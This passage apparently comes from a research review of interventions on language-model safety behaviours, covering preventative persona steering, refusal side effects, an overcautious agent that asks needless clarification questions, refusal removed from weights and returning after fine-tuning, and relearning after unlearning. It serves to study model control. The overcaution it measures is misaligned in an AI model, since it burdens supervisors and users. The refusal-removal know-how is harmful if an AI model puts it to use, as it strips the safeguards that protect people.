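Preventative steering is meant to avoid such damage. Developers add a persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning, so that training shifts the weights less toward the trait, and remove the vector afterwards. Editing the activations thus changes how the model's weights are edited. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 new facts. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6 to 93 percent, but it also hallucinated more. Steering the finished model until hallucination returned to its old level cut accuracy on the new facts to 37 percent. Preventative steering reduced hallucination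 by the same amount and left accuracy at 79 percent.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering along the matching vector with steering along other vectors, a control that many localization studies lack. Fine-tuning on strongly "evil" answers raised the trait score to about 92, and steering with the matching vector held it to 33. A random vector of the same length left 98 percent of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95 percent, so the direction matters. However, the method also blocked some harmless learning. When every training answer was in capital letters, a model trained without steering wrote 99 percent of its letters in capitals, compared with about half for a model trained with it.

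In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests, but refusal changed a lot. With the hallucination vector at full strength, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61 to 22 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72 to 4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Hallucination itself fell much less. Tang and colleagues suspect that this apparent benefit came mostly from counteracting the fine-tuning data, which had weakened refusals. With the sycophancy vector, successful attacks on Llama rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent on one benchmark, while another benchmark showed a small improvement. Each result comes from a single run, so the small shifts may be noise, but the large ones show that a vector chosen for one trait can affect refusal more than it affects that trait.

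### An agent that asks unnecessary questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* measures steering and weight edits on the same scale. An agent sees a one-line instruction and three items, and has to either act or ask a question. Qwen2.5-3B asked a needless question on 84 percent of clear requests. A fixed rule stood in for the human supervisor, and two people later checked samples of its verdicts. The study scores an intervention by the burden it leaves on the supervisor,

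$$B = \frac{W + 2I}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes, $W$ is how many the supervisor watched, and $I$ is how many of those needed an intervention. Watching 61 of 200 episodes and intervening in 10 gives $(61 + 20)/200 = 0.405$. Failures that nobody watched cost nothing, and the supervisor watches less as trust grows, so the burden measures effort and not the error rate.

The steering method used two probes and acted only when one indicated that the request was clear and the other indicated that the model was about to ask a question anyway. The localized edit used adapters in eight layers around the point where steering worked, with 3.3 million trained parameters. The comparison edit used adapters in all 36 layers, with 15 million parameters trained on the same corrections. Without intervention, Qwen's burden was between 1.40 and 1.54. It fell to 0.385 with steering, 0.225 with the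 localized edit, and 0.205 with the edit to all layers.

The edit to all layers cost the model 11 to 14 of about 100 useful questions, more than the limit of ten fixed in advance. To pass, an edit also had to halve the interventions and the burden and lose no more than five points on a small test of general ability. The table shows how many runs passed in each model:

| Model | Localized edit | Edit to all layers |
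|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Steering had found a direction that controlled the decision in all five models, so success at steering doesn't guarantee that an edit in the same place will work. The results from Gemma may help explain why. With adapters in three layers, the model couldn't learn the corrections at all, and with adapters in 8 to 12 layers, it learned never to ask. It learned when to ask only with adapters in 18 of the 26 layers. Apparently, an edit can be large enough for the model to learn a correction but too small for it to learn the exceptions. The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting which models would suit a localized edit, one based on the angle between two directions and one on the depth of the best layer, and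 both failed on new models.

The evidence for the steering direction learned from the interventions also needs a qualification, because the random directions had a weaker dose. The steering direction flipped 72 to 100 percent of the needless questions, while the random directions flipped almost none. At the weaker dose, the steering direction flipped only 12 to 20 percent in four of the five models. In Gemma, a direction for the general style of asking questions flipped all 76 cases at that dose, while the steering direction flipped 9.

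The study also shows why monitoring and steering can need different descriptions. In four of the models, a probe could detect that a request was clear even when the model went on to ask for clarification. In the two where the researchers tried changing the direction this probe read, the model's decisions hardly changed, so the direction was useful for monitoring but not for steering.

### Behaviors that return after further training

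Glass and colleagues built the removal of refusal into the weights of five models, which cut refusals of harmful requests from 90 to 6 percent on average. They then fine-tuned the models on an ordinary instruction dataset in which about one example in a thousand is a refusal. Refusals rose to 61 percent. The researchers measure how much of the edit's effect survived as

$$\mathcal P = \frac{R_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{tuned}}}{R_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{edited}}},$$

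where $R$ is the refusal rate. For Llama-3.1-8B this is $(0.96 - 0.51)/(0.96 - 0.01)$, or 0.47, and the average was 0.31. After reinforcement learning from human feedback it was 0.98, but on different data, so the two figures don't compare the training methods.

Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79 percent of the edit in any run, so the models must have recovered refusal by some other route, which nobody has traced. Inspecting the weights would have suggested that the edit was still working. The result also suggests that freezing a region of weights may not preserve safety. If refusal can return while an edit against it stays in place, it could presumably also disappear while the weights that once produced it stay frozen.

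Unlearning has a similar weakness. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes early studies in which a little fine-tuning on the deleted material quickly restored it, and finds that harmless text can do the same. Deleted answers returned after training on examples with the same sentence format but different subjects, but not after training on examples about the same subjects in another format. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models quickly regained deleted material after three standard unlearning methods. A new method resisted recovery better, though not as well as retraining without the material. Recovery can be partial. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retrained models stayed below their original accuracy, and the gap grew with the amount removed.

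However, slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned it on a version with some rules deleted. The longer the fine-tuning ran, the longer the network took to relearn the deleted rules. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from scratch, because the network first had to undo the suppression from fine-tuning. Relearning time therefore depends on both how much knowledge is left and how strongly training has suppressed it.

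### New inputs and later versions of a model

Depth in the network matters differently for weight edits than for steering. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unsafe medical advice and measured how far the behavior spread to questions about home repairs. They applied the inverse of the normal distribution function to the rates of unsafe answers in both topics, which put the results for five models close to a single line. A steeper slope means the behavior spreads more as it grows stronger in medicine. The slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Training the later layers also gave the lower slope in the nine other pairs of topics, though not for sycophancy.

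When Mukherjee and colleagues steered activations instead, the slope did not fall with depth, and middle layers had the strongest effect. The identity equates one particular weight edit with one particular activation edit, so it doesn't imply that training a layer and steering at that layer will generalize in the same way.

Persona vectors can stay useful through much of training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22 percent of its pretraining, and the vectors still steered the finished chat model. Their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. The steering effect may come from the small part the vectors share. The difference hardly matters for steering, but a researcher who took the early vector for the model's own representation of evil would have been mostly wrong about its direction.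 *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a whole map of traits would survive fine-tuning.

### How the candidate descriptions compare

In the table below, a description counts as contradicted if any direct test went against it, even if another test favored it, because a safety measure has to work reliably. For equivalent rewriting, an algebraic argument counts as a test, and SAE latents and parameter components get credit only because their training objectives rotate with the model.

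The one favorable result for single weights comes from Wei and colleagues, who could remove safety-critical weights with little loss of other abilities. Results for neurons are mixed, since NeST lowered performance on general tests but SafeNeuron reported protection during fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues found that activation directions worked better than random ones, but Tang and colleagues found side effects, and Glass and colleagues found that the effect can fade. The evidence that intervening on parameter components spares other abilities comes only from deleting two Python completions in a small model. Researchers have mostly measured coordinate-independent quantities and have seldom used them to intervene.

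Neurons and heads reserved during training do best, partly because developers choose the location instead of having to find it, but the favorable evidence comes from small models.

| Description | Survives rewriting | Found again | Beats random locations | Spares other abilities | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights | contradicted | contradicted | untested | supported | contradicted |
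| MLP neurons | supported | contradicted | untested | contradicted | supported |
| Attention heads | supported | untested | contradicted | untested | untested |
| Activation directions | supported | untested | supported | contradicted | contradicted |
| SAE latents | supported | contradicted | supported | untested | untested |
| Parameter components | supported | contradicted | untested | supported | untested |
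| Differences between fine-tuned weights | untested | untested | untested | contradicted | untested |
| Coordinate-independent quantities | supported | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Neurons and heads reserved in training | supported | supported | untested | supported | supported |
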